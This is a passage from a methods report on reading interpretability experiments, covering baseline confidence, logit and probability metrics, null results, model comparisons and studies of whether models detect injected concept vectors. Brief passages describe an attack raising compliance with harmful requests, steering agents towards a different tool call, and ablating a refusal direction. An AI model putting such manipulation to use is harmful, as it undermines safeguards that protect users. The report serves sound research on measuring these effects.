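and the slope of the change is −0.2. An unusually low baseline is partly an unlucky measurement, so the next measurement tends to be higher even without an intervention. The same happens when a researcher selects prompts for their extreme scores in a noisy pilot and then uses those scores as the baseline.

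Noise in the baseline measurements can create a false trend between the baseline and the change. This hardly matters if the baselines come from the logits of a single run, which are precise, and cover a wide range. It matters more if the baselines are close together, or if the researcher estimates them from a few sampled answers, as in the experiment with 10 continuations per token. The best check is to measure every baseline twice. The slope of the second measurement on the first shows what to expect without an intervention. If that slope is 0.8, then a slope of 0.8 between the entropy before and after the intervention is little evidence of an effect. Using one baseline measurement for the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the change removes the false trend when there is no effect.

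Noise can also distort the estimate of a specific effect. If it lowered the fitted slope in case A from 0.5 to 0.4, the regression would adjust too little for the difference in baselines and give a specific effect of −0.4 logits when the true effect is zero. Dividing the fitted slope by the slope from the repeated baselines corrects this if the errors are independent and similar for both types of prompt.

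The regression needs many different questions, because extra trials on the same question don't add baselines. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* runs 750 steered trials on each control question, one for each combination of 10 concepts, 15 layers and 5 strengths, but has only 20 questions. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole questions. A separate line for each layer and strength is also worth fitting, because a slope of 0.9 under weak injection and 0.1 under strong injection would average to 0.5, which fits neither condition.

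## Judging null results, selectivity and comparisons between models

Readers of a paper usually can't rerun the experiment or adjust for baseline entropy themselves, but they can often use a few reported figures to work out what result baseline entropy alone could have produced and how much of the paper's claim is still supported.

### "This component does not matter"

Suppose a paper ablates an attention head on 100 prompts and no answer changes. This shows only that no other token overtook the top token on any prompt. If the top token leads the runner-up by at least 3 logits on every prompt, ablating a head that contributes 1 logit to that lead would change no answers, even though 1 logit is a lot for a single head.

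When there are no flips, the margins bound how much the runner-up could have gained on the leader. If 20 of the 100 prompts have margins below 0.5 logits, the runner-up gained less than 0.5 logits on the leader on each of those 20. On a prompt with a margin of 6, it could have gained almost 6 without causing a flip. The absence of flips doesn't rule out a change in the other direction, because strengthening the leader can't cause one.

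Logit differences give a tighter bound. Suppose the ablation changes the logit difference by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across the 100 prompts, so the standard error is 0.12. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size. Ferrara runs this test in reverse and reports the smallest size that the data can rule out:

bound = |average change| + 1.645 × standard error

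The bound here is 0.30 logits at the 5 per cent level. A shift of that size moves the probability of a yes/no answer by at most 7.5 percentage points, whatever the baseline.

The average effect can be small even when the effects on individual prompts are large. Logits from a single run contain very little measurement error, so the standard deviation of 1.2 reflects real differences between prompts. The head typically moves the logit difference by about 1 logit, but in opposite directions on different prompts. A paper that claims a component does nothing should therefore also report the average absolute change.

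If a paper gives no interval, the next figure to look for is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the experiment would usually detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detection at the 5 per cent level, it is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.34 logits in this example. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends including it in the sentence that reports the null result. The calculated figure can be too small if the observations are related. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates a minimum detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations from 195 probes, but acknowledges that the true figure is larger because the probes come from only 75 prompts.

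A null result also needs evidence that the test can detect a real effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) checks this by ablating directions that should matter, chosen for their influence on a concept word's logit. The test detected 79 per cent of them at one layer of Pythia-160M and all of them at another. At one layer of Pythia-410M, it detected only 7 per cent. But in 93 per cent of cases at that layer, the ablation harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions, so the check had failed and a null result there would be weak evidence.

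Even a tight bound applies only to the intervention that produced it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which Qwen3-1.7B chose that option by 68 percentage points, yet fewer than 2 per cent of its explanations mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then erased a direction that predicted which option the expert had named. The estimated effect on the explanation's first token was zero, with an interval of about ±0.3 per cent of the change that naming a different option would cause. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the explanation's use of the expert's opinion is "not established", because the model could have used it through another direction or component.

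According to the same study, identical text does not prove that an intervention had no effect. When the model always picks the top token, the text changes only if the intervention changes which token ranks first. A paper that reports unchanged answers without margins or logits therefore supports only the claim that its intervention changed no answers on the prompts tested.

### When a patch flips an answer but an ablation does not

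A component can appear unimportant in an ablation test yet flip the answer when patched. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains this with a simple model in which each component contributes separately to a score whose sign decides the answer. Ablation removes only the component's contribution on the current prompt, whereas patching replaces it with the contribution from another prompt, which changes the score by the difference between the two.

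Suppose three components each contribute −0.5 on the current prompt and +1 on the other prompt, while the rest of the network contributes +0.5 on both. The score on the current prompt is then −1.

| Intervention | Change in score | Score afterwards | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | No |
| Patch any one component | +1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate any one component | +0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three | +1.5 | +0.5 | Yes |

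Whether patching and ablation disagree depends on the margin. A single patch and a single ablation would both flip the answer if the score started at −0.4, and neither would if it started at −2. In logits, the patch has three times the effect of the ablation at every starting point.

Khemais links this kind of redundancy to recovery scores above 1, but the example doesn't produce them. The other prompt has a score of +3.5, so each patch closes 1.5 of a 4.5-logit gap, a recovery score of 0.33. One patch could overshoot only if the rest of the network differed between the prompts in the opposite direction.

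Khemais also tested small transformers trained to look up the value paired with a key. A marker indicated whether the displayed token was the key itself or a code for it. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP flipped the answer in 85 per cent of 20 prompt pairs, while ablating it left 57 per cent of answers correct. Ablation therefore changed many answers too, so both methods showed that the MLP mattered, but they gave different estimates of how much.

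This pattern doesn't require self-repair, since nothing in the simple model reacts to the ablation. Showing that a component is dispensable requires ablating it together with the other candidates. A null result from ablating it alone shows only that it is unnecessary while the others remain intact.

### "The intervention affects task A but not task B"

Suppose an ablation lowers the correct answer's logit by 3 on two yes/no tasks. The correct answer starts 2 logits ahead on task A and 8 ahead on task B.

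| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, before → after | 2 → −1 | 8 → 5 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.88 → 0.27 | 0.9997 → 0.993 |
| Fall in probability | 61 points | 0.6 points |
| Increase in the probability of an error | 6-fold | 20-fold |

The ablation does almost a hundred times as much damage to task A as to task B when the damage is measured by probability. The damage is equal in logits, and errors increase proportionally more on task B. Researchers who reported only the fall in probability could easily conclude that the component is specific to task A.

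Statisticians also describe effect modification as an interaction, here between the ablation and the task. An interaction is removable if an order-preserving rescaling of the outcome makes it disappear, as converting probabilities to logits does here. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Driving 10 km/h faster on a 100-kilometre journey saves 30 minutes if the car was going at 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was going at 60, so the interaction appears when the outcome is measured as travel time and disappears when it is measured as speed.

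Loftus (1978) raised the problem for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. In a hypothetical experiment, the probability of a correct response falls faster over time in one condition than in another. Whether this shows faster forgetting depends on how memory quality translates into the probability of a correct response. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it. Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed the field 33 years later and found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the issue.

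Interpretability researchers have an advantage over memory researchers because they know exactly how softmax turns logits into probabilities. But an interaction in logits may also be removable by a change of scale. If a larger residual stream halves every logit difference, the difference falls from 2 to 1 on task A and from 8 to 4 on task B. Task B's drop is four times as large, although both differences fall by the same proportion.

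An order-preserving rescaling cannot turn a rise into a fall. If an intervention raises the correct answer's probability on task A and lowers it on task B, its effects on the two tasks differ on every such scale. The effects also differ if the tasks' order reverses. For example, if the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50 on task A and from 0.80 to 0.70 on task B, task A starts higher and ends lower, so its drop is larger on every such scale. If both tasks start at the same value, the one that ends lower has always lost more, which is another reason to match the baselines of control prompts.

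A rule from Garcia Marques et al. (2014) helps when a paper reports only four averages, one for each task before and after the intervention. It compares the effects of the intervention, the task and their interaction, and the smallest of the three can't support a conclusion that holds on every scale. In the table of two tasks, the intervention effect is 0.62 (the sum of the two falls in probability), the task effect is 0.84 (the difference between the tasks' combined probabilities) and the interaction is 0.61 (the difference between the two falls). The interaction is the smallest, so the apparent selectivity depends on the scale.

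An effect that reverses sign between tasks doesn't prove that the intervention acts specifically on one of them, because a general loss of confidence also lowers positive logit differences and raises negative ones. Readers should check whether each task's logit difference was positive or negative before the intervention.

Selective damage can be misleading, as Khemais's small transformers show. In one network, ablating a single attention head made the model misread 93 per cent of prompts with an uncoded key, but it still answered 96 per cent of the coded ones correctly. Ablating the same head together with the MLP in its layer made the model misread 98 per cent of the coded prompts and almost none of the others. According to the theory, an ablation that removes equal support from both formats breaks whichever one has the smaller margin, which accounts fairly well for the first result. The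 larger ablation also shifted the scores of both formats in one direction, by about 6 logits on average, enough to reverse which format failed.

Even a clear effect on one task may not be specific to it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) identified five heads whose ablation had larger effects than random or layer-matched controls on held-out data, but their specificity to the task was not robust. A claim that a component is selective for one task over another requires the baseline logit differences and the changes in logits for both. If a paper reports only probabilities or accuracy, readers can conclude that the model's answers changed more on the first task, but not that the component contributes more to it.

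### "Model X is more steerable than model Y"

Models can start with very different levels of confidence, especially if one is a base model and the other has been post-trained to act as an assistant. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token and roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It was typically two to five times lower in post-trained models than in base models, and up to ten times lower at the start of a response (1.2 instead of 12).

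*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured a smaller change at successive stages of training. Average entropy was 1.175 nats in a base Mistral model, 1.055 after fine-tuning on example responses and 0.776 after further training on preferences between responses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning also concentrated the distribution of a response's first token, beyond what fine-tuning had done.

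Suppose a base model gives 12 tokens equal probability, while its post-trained version gives one token 0.955 and another 0.045 (a branching factor of 1.2). An intervention adds 2 logits to one of the base model's 12 tokens and to the less likely token in the post-trained model. In the base model, the token's probability rises from 0.08 to 0.40 and it becomes the top choice. In the post-trained model, the token's probability rises from 0.045 to 0.26 and the top choice stays the same. If we count only changes in the top choice, only the base model appears steerable, even though both tokens received the same logit increase.

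Using the same text for every model doesn't equalise their baseline entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. When five post-trained models read responses to the same 20 prompts, each had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. So if a study steers several models partway through responses that one of them wrote, that model will tend to start from a more confident baseline. The gap between a model's own responses and other models' was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion, so it could also create a false trend with model size.

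Intervention strengths may not be comparable between models either. Fan and colleagues found that the useful range of steering strengths for one method was more than 20 times smaller in a Llama model than in the other two models they tested. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how experimental choices can produce an apparent effect of scale. They first steered five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and strength, and measured the probability of the target's first token. Steerability rose steadily with model size. However, the vectors' length ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the residual stream's length and was not clearly related to model size.

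They then set each vector's length as a fraction of the residual stream's length, chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, and measured the difference in log-probability between target and control words. Steering still worked in every model, but its effect no longer increased significantly with size. The estimated slope was 0.31 nats per doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. At the upper limit, the effect would grow by 3.3 nats over the whole range of sizes, compared with average effects of 7 to 17 nats in the individual models. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the result as no detectable trend.

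They also tested whether the metric alone could explain the original trend. With unscaled vectors and a fixed layer and strength, the log-probability measure gave a slope of 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62. They conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. But this interval barely includes zero, so it is weak evidence that changing the metric alone removes the trend.

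A comparison between models should report each model's baseline at the measured tokens, its change in logits, and the vector's length relative to the residual stream. Matching relative lengths does not guarantee equal internal effects, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Without these figures, a paper can show that one model's output changed more under the settings tested, but not that its internal representations are easier to steer.

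### "The effect is large"

Raising the probability of a yes/no answer by 20 percentage points takes a shift of 0.8 logits from a baseline of 0.40, but 5.5 logits from 0.001. A paper that reports such a rise therefore has to give the baseline.

A flipped answer gives a lower bound on how much a rival gained on the leading answer, just as a null result gives an upper bound. A flip from a margin of 4 means some rival gained at least 4 logits, but a flip from a margin of 0.1 may need a gain of just over 0.1. Readers should therefore check how many flips came from near-ties. In vision-language models, *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) found a margin of less than 0.3 at 93 per cent of the tokens where answers diverged, compared with 12 per cent of other tokens. If a paper uses recovery scores, readers should also check for small gaps between the clean and corrupted runs.

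A large effect may also have little to do with the concept being studied. The largest effect in Eftekharizadeh's study came from a direction that predicted the expert's choice, but directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it. Without baselines, gaps or a matched control, a large effect shows only that the intervention changed the output on the tested prompts.

### When the unadjusted effect is the right one

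Adjusting for the baseline can give the wrong answer when the question is what users will see. Suppose two models refuse a harmful request, with refusal ahead of compliance by 2 logits in the first and 8 in the second. An attack adds 3 logits to compliance in both. The first model then complies 73 per cent of the time and the second 0.7 per cent. The attack has the same effect on the logits, but a company deciding which model to deploy should care about the compliance rates. The second model's confidence helps protect it, and adjusting for confidence would hide this advantage.

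The same argument applies to studies of post-training. If post-training makes a model's answers harder to change partly by making the model more confident, a comparison that holds confidence constant leaves out that part of the effect.

Sometimes what matters is whether the output flips. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards calling a different tool, such as one that sends a message instead of one that schedules a meeting. Across eight models, steering produced the chosen tool's full name in 56 to 78 per cent of 210 test cases, compared with at most 1 per cent without steering. As they increased the steering strength, the internal representation moved smoothly but the call switched at a single point. An agent either calls a tool or doesn't, so a smooth change in the logits would be a poor substitute for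 this result.

A behavioural metric has to capture the whole behaviour. When the same study offered three of the models 150 tools, steering almost always produced the right first token, but the full tool name was correct only 20 to 25 per cent of the time. The prompts and sampling settings should also resemble real use. For example, always taking the top token would hide the 0.7 per cent compliance rate, even though that rate amounts to about 6,700 harmful responses per million requests.

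The behavioural argument for using unadjusted effects is convincing for claims about behaviour, but it doesn't justify using them to claim that a component is specialised or that a model represents a concept more strongly.

### What a report should disclose

- Whether the claim is about behaviour or internal mechanisms, and the main metric chosen to test it.
- The baseline logit differences, margins and target mass for each task and model, including how many prompts were near-ties.
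- The change in logits with an interval, alongside any probabilities, flip rates or recovery scores.
- For a null, the smallest effect that the data rule out and evidence that the test could detect a real effect.
- The site and size of the intervention, the replacement value for an ablation, and how the researchers chose them.
- The matched controls, and the number of prompts removed by each filter.
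- For comparisons between models, the chat format, the measured token position and which model wrote any text in the prompt.

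## Worked case: do models detect concepts injected into their activations?

Several research groups have added a concept's steering vector to a language model's activations and asked the model whether it notices an injected thought. They agree that models sometimes answer "yes" but disagree about why. Injection might make the model less sure of a "no" answer to any question, or it might affect questions about injection more than other questions. The model might also have information about which concept the researcher injected, or even represent its own state as altered. These explanations need different evidence, and telling the first two apart depends mostly on the baseline.

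### The original experiment and its control

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. Each vector was the model's activation on a request to talk about the word, minus its average activation on the same request with other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one. A vector was added to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the response. A response counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

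Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. The production Claude models gave no false positives over 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-positive rate could be up to about 4 per cent, which is too low to explain the successes. A tendency to talk about the concept is also unlikely to explain the "yes" answers. When told it could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections.

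Random vectors had much less effect. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8 (the main experiment used strength 2), and even then it reported something on only 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. This counts against the idea that concept vectors point towards "yes", because reversing such a vector should push towards "no". But if the vectors work by making the model less confident, reversing them would still have that effect.

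Lindsey ran a control with unrelated questions, and the rate of "yes" answers did not rise. How large a shift toward "yes" this rules out depends on how unlikely "yes" was without the injection. Suppose a control question gets no "yes" answers in 50 trials with an injection. The true rate could still be as high as 7 per cent, which corresponds to a logit difference of −2.6 between "yes" and "no". If the difference was −4 without the injection, the injection added at most 1.4 logits. If it was −12, as it might be for an obvious factual question, the injection could have added 9.4 logits without producing a single "yes".

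A loss of confidence is just as hard to detect. Shrinking a logit difference of −12 by three quarters gives −3, or a 5 per cent chance of "yes". The same proportional shrinkage would account for another of Lindsey's results. Opus 4.1 answered "yes" to "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" on 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent with one, although only 2 of the 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept. A 20 per cent rate corresponds to a logit difference of −1.39, and shrinking that by three quarters raises the rate to 41 per cent.

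Lindsey's experiment shows that the answers of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 depend on the injection, and that the vectors do not turn every "no" into a "yes". The control measured only answer rates, so the experiment doesn't show that the logits move further on the injection question than on other questions.

### Measuring the shift in logits

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet directly measures the yes-minus-no logit difference in small open-weight models. Godet added a vector for text in capital letters at the last token of the prompt. In Mistral 22B, the logit difference followed the same pattern across layers and injection strengths for the question about injection and the question about 1+1=3. Godet concludes that injection confuses the model and moves all yes/no answers towards an even split.

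That conclusion rests on a narrow basis of one arithmetic question and mainly one vector. A reader of Godet's article repeated the test in two Gemma 2 models with vectors for other words. The curves for the injection question and the control rose together for some words and separated for others. With the vector for "logic" in the 27-billion-parameter model, the answer to the injection question changed to "yes" while the control stayed below its starting point.

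*Detecting the Disturbance* tested a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, with ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths. It injected each vector only at the tokens of one sentence, then asked whether the model had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the logit difference was −3.96. At layer 0 and the highest strength, it rose by 3.19 on this question and by 3.22 on factual controls. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average.

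The paper also reports a detection accuracy of 97.3 per cent for the strongest setting, but that figure counts any value above −3.96 as a detection. A rise of 3.19 brings the average to only −0.77, so the model's output still favoured "no" on average.

The same model did much better at locating an injection. Given ten sentences, it picked the one with the injection 88 per cent of the time at the best setting, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Given two sentences with injections of different strengths, it picked the stronger one up to 83 per cent of the time. A general push towards "yes" can't favour one sentence number over another, so these results show that information about the position and strength of an injection can affect the model's answer.

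The model may be able to locate the sentence without recognising an injected thought. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention to the affected sentence more than to any other. The sentence's number may therefore be the most likely completion just because the sentence stands out. Asking the model to pick any sentence, with the same injection, would test this. The baseline may also help explain why the model did better here than on the yes/no question. If the ten numbers start with similar logits, a small advantage can decide the answer, whereas "yes" starts almost 4 logits behind.

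*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) extended both tasks to six Llama and Gemma models. All the models with at least 2 billion parameters beat chance at their best settings. But in a separate test, averaged over all settings, Llama 8B located the sentence 16.8 per cent of the time (chance was 10) and picked the stronger injection 44.1 per cent of the time (chance was 50). The ability is real but limited to certain layers and strengths. The paper also reports the 0.999 correlation, but for the same model, layers and strengths as before, so it is not independent confirmation.

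*Introspection or Entropy* compares logit shifts in 14 open-weight models after injecting 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths. Its score is the shift on the injection question minus the shift on factual controls. The average score was +0.013, but individual models ranged from −2.83 for Qwen-32B to +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. The paper's 95 per cent interval for the average, −0.14 to +0.16, is too narrow for a claim about models in general. If each model counts as one observation, the four most extreme scores alone imply an interval of at least 1 logit on either side of the average.

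The article also tests whether the answer depends on the concept, by asking each model about one named concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the named one. This is good evidence against concept-specific recognition in these models' first answer token, but a model could still detect an injection without identifying the concept.

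The reversed questions gave mixed averages for each model, but strongly positive and strongly negative logit differences both tended to move towards zero. Loss of confidence therefore seems to be a large part of the effect, though the mixed averages suggest that injection also pushes some models in one direction.

### Why the shifts agree in one study and vary widely in another

Unequal baselines explain much of the most negative score in *Introspection or Entropy*. In Qwen-32B, the logit difference started at −2.4 on the injection question and −8.9 on the factual controls. The controls rose by 3.55 logits, which is 40 per cent of the way to zero. The same proportional shift would raise the injection question by 0.96. Subtracting the controls' rise gives a score of −2.6, compared with the measured −2.83, even if the model treated both kinds of question the same way.

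Two smaller models fit the same pattern, with baselines that differed by only 2.3 and 0.4 logits and scores of −0.52 and −0.35. The large positive scores, +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B and +3.27 in Llama-3B, could come from injection questions having lower baselines than the controls or from a real specific effect. Comparing questions with equal baselines within each model would distinguish between these explanations.

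The injection position also differs. In *Introspection or Entropy*, the vector remains active at the token that produces the answer, where it can directly enlarge the residual stream and shrink the logit difference through normalisation. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the vector is applied only to an earlier sentence and can reach the answer only through attention. It therefore has less opportunity to shrink the logit difference directly, so unequal baselines should matter less.

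The shifts can also be similar because the vector is injected near the end of the network, where little computation remains that could treat the questions differently. The vector's effect on "yes" and "no" is then about the same for every question. *Introspection or Entropy* reports that the correlation between the two shifts in an 8-billion-parameter model was 0.40 at layer 5 and 0.996 at layer 35, the deepest layer tested.

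This can't explain the near-perfect agreement in *Detecting the Disturbance*, which appears even after injections at layer 0. If the effect there is a constant push, the baselines don't matter, but if it is shrinkage, the controls must also have started close to −3.96. Injections at layers 16 through 30 all shifted both questions by about −0.4 logits, which is odd because a late injection on an earlier sentence has few remaining layers in which to affect the answer. Some difference between the baseline runs and the injected runs may have contributed to both shifts. Running both protocols on Llama 3.1 8B, with baselines for every question, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the protocol and how much from the model.

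### Removing the injection before asking

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided the problem of an active injection by removing the vector before they asked the question. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first turn of a fixed conversation. A transformer caches attention information from earlier tokens, so traces of the injection remained in the cache even though the text was identical with and without steering.

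When the first turn contained only a plain explanation of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When it also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The effect of injection grew from about 0.4 to 4.4 logits, so the higher baseline can't account for the difference. Meaningless text of the same length had only a minor effect with this wording of the question, so the number of steered tokens is also an unlikely explanation.

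Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors. The larger increase therefore can't be explained by vector length alone. The comparison is weaker evidence against general disturbance as the cause, because a random vector usually disturbs the output less than a concept vector of equal length.

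The control questions can reveal non-specific effects. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected a vector from a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The vector raised "yes" by 16.6 points on ambiguous controls but only 2.0 points on the injection question, so they did not treat this as detection.

They also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffling the list between trials. Mutual information measures how much the choice reveals about the concept. The highest value for any prompt was 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17, roughly enough to distinguish three equally likely groups of concepts. The prompt with the 39.9 per cent result gave 1.05 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" almost every time it was injected, but it also gave that answer on 43 per cent of all trials.

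Both values are token probabilities computed from layer 62 of 64, not the model's final answers. The calculation removes the "no injection" option and rescales the other nine, so it can find a clear preference among the concepts even when their target mass is low. The results show that information about the concept persists after steering ends, and a bias towards words related to the concept can't explain the choice of a shuffled number. They don't show that the model uses this information to decide whether an injection occurred.

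### A rough check on the averages

The following rough calculation is this report's own. It uses the averages published by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues to test two simple explanations, a constant push towards "yes" and a proportional loss of confidence. The rise from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent moves the logit difference from −4.82 to −0.41. This could be a push of 4.4 logits or a shrinking of the difference to about a twelfth of its original value. The baselines for the confident questions are assumptions, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give them only as approximately 0 and 100 per cent.

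| Question | "Yes" before | Predicted by constant push | Predicted by shrinkage | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.8% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 39.1 points |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 98.8% | 50% | At most 8.0 points |
| Confident "no" | 0.01% | 0.8% | 31% | Under 0.2 points |
| Confident "yes" | 99.99% | Almost 100% | 69% | Under 0.2 points |

A constant push alone predicts far too large a change on ambiguous questions, and shrinkage alone predicts far too large a change on confident ones. Combining them predicts too low a "yes" probability on the injection question, even if the controls moved as far as the published limits allow, from 50 to 58 per cent on ambiguous questions and from 0.01 to about 0.2 per cent on confident "no" questions. A straight line through those two points, on a plot of logit differences before and after injection, predicts about 4 per cent. The measured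 39.9 per cent is 2.7 logits higher. If the confident "no" questions started at one in a million instead, the prediction would be about 12 per cent, still well short of the measured value.

The calculation treats each average as if it came from a single typical question. The 39.9 per cent is an average over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector, so injection might have had a very large effect in some cases and almost none in others. Shifts on the ambiguous questions could also have cancelled out. Some of these questions may not have started near 50 per cent, although even the average for an equal mix of questions at 1 and 99 per cent should have risen by about 22 points under a constant push.

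The controls that the model often gets wrong are harder to dismiss. Their rise of up to 25.8 percentage points requires a shift of at least 1.1 logits, or 3.6 if the starting probability was 1 per cent. In several conditions these questions moved further than the injection question, though not with the document that produced the 39.9 per cent result. Injection may therefore affect uncertain factual answers and answers about injection in some of the same ways.

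No single explanation fits the other prompts and models either. With a poetic document, injection lowered Qwen's probability of "yes" from 47 per cent. A constant push towards "yes" would have raised it, and shrinkage would have left it almost unchanged. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document raised the false-positive rate to 97 per cent. The published accuracy of 37.9 per cent implies that injection lowered the probability of "yes" to about 73 per cent, which is consistent with a loss of confidence. Without a document, injection raised the same model's probability of "yes" by 50.5 percentage points.

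Neither simple account explains the averages for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. An effect specific to the injection question is still plausible, but proving it would require controls that start from the same baseline.

### Detection without reliable naming

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, repeats Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open-weight models. Depending on the layer, the claimed detection rate ranged from 3.6 to 53.9 per cent of injections for Qwen3-235B and from 4.3 to 31.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model named more than about 14 per cent of the concepts correctly at any layer. There were no false positives, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-positive rates could be as high as 12 and 7 per cent. The detection rates leave out incoherent responses, which were common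 at high injection strengths.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If it had partial information about the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. Three further results support a separation between detecting and naming:

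- Stopping the injection before the response hardly changed detection, but made the model mention the concept much less often at middle and late layers.
- Placing the concept word in the conversation beforehand improved naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4.
- Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

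The late correct answers suggest that continued steering gradually makes the concept more likely to appear in the text. If the vector stays active while the model answers, then naming the concept correctly is weak evidence that the model identified it internally. Lederman and Mahowald raise a similar objection to the nine-concept test of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, arguing that the effects of steering may persist without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

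The closest controls in Lederman and Mahowald kept the format of the injection prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into another model, about which it had no information, as into itself. At layers where this did not happen, injection still made it claim to feel hands on up to 29 per cent of trials and say that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3 per cent. Both rates are well below the 53.9 per cent for its own injections, but the difference is only 1 to 2 logits. If the log-odds of "yes" were that much lower for the questions about hands and cows before injection, the same shift could produce all three rates. Qwen's answers to those questions without injection were all "no", but they don't show how close it was to "yes", so they don't rule this out.

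The factual controls have a similar limitation. Under injection, Qwen's answers stayed at "no" for most questions it had initially answered "no", but its "yes" rates fell to 54.0 and 51.5 per cent on two it had initially answered "yes". Rates near 50 per cent are consistent with a loss of confidence on uncertain questions, but they are averages over many layers and strengths, so they could also reflect a mix of unchanged and reversed answers.

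Readings from intermediate layers give better evidence of a specific effect. Even on trials where the models denied an injection, the middle layers often showed a ratio of "yes" to "no" probability at least ten times its normal value. On factual control questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged. A push towards "yes" or a loss of confidence would have raised the ratio on both kinds of question. These readings do not necessarily match the model's final answer, but they suggest that it processes questions about injection differently from factual ones.

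Lederman and Mahowald first interpreted the lower detection rates for another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about Qwen itself also lowered detection. The original comparison had changed the prompt's length as well as its subject.

### How post-training changes the baseline

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Gemma3-27B could distinguish injected from ordinary trials only after post-training. The base model claimed a detection on 42.3 per cent of ordinary trials and about 40 per cent of injected ones. The post-trained model had no false positives and detected some injections. The change in baseline complicates this comparison. A loss of confidence can hardly raise the base model's "yes" rate, because its logit difference is already about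 −0.3, but it can raise the rate much more in a model that almost always says "no".

In OLMo-3.1-32B, the effect of injection reversed between training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, when false positives were still common, injection lowered the "yes" rate by 11.5 points. After training on preferences between responses, when false positives had almost disappeared, injection raised the rate by 9.8 points. Loss of confidence would produce this reversal if the earlier model said "yes" more than half the time without an injection.

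Macar and colleagues also removed the direction associated with refusals from the post-trained Gemma model. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They conclude that refusal training hides an existing ability to detect injections, but a general shift towards "yes" could explain much of the increase in detection. That increase corresponds to 2.7 logits, and the same shift would raise a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent to 7.3 per cent. A rate as low as 0.5 per cent could easily appear as zero in a modest number of trials. These figures therefore don't show that the model became better at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one.

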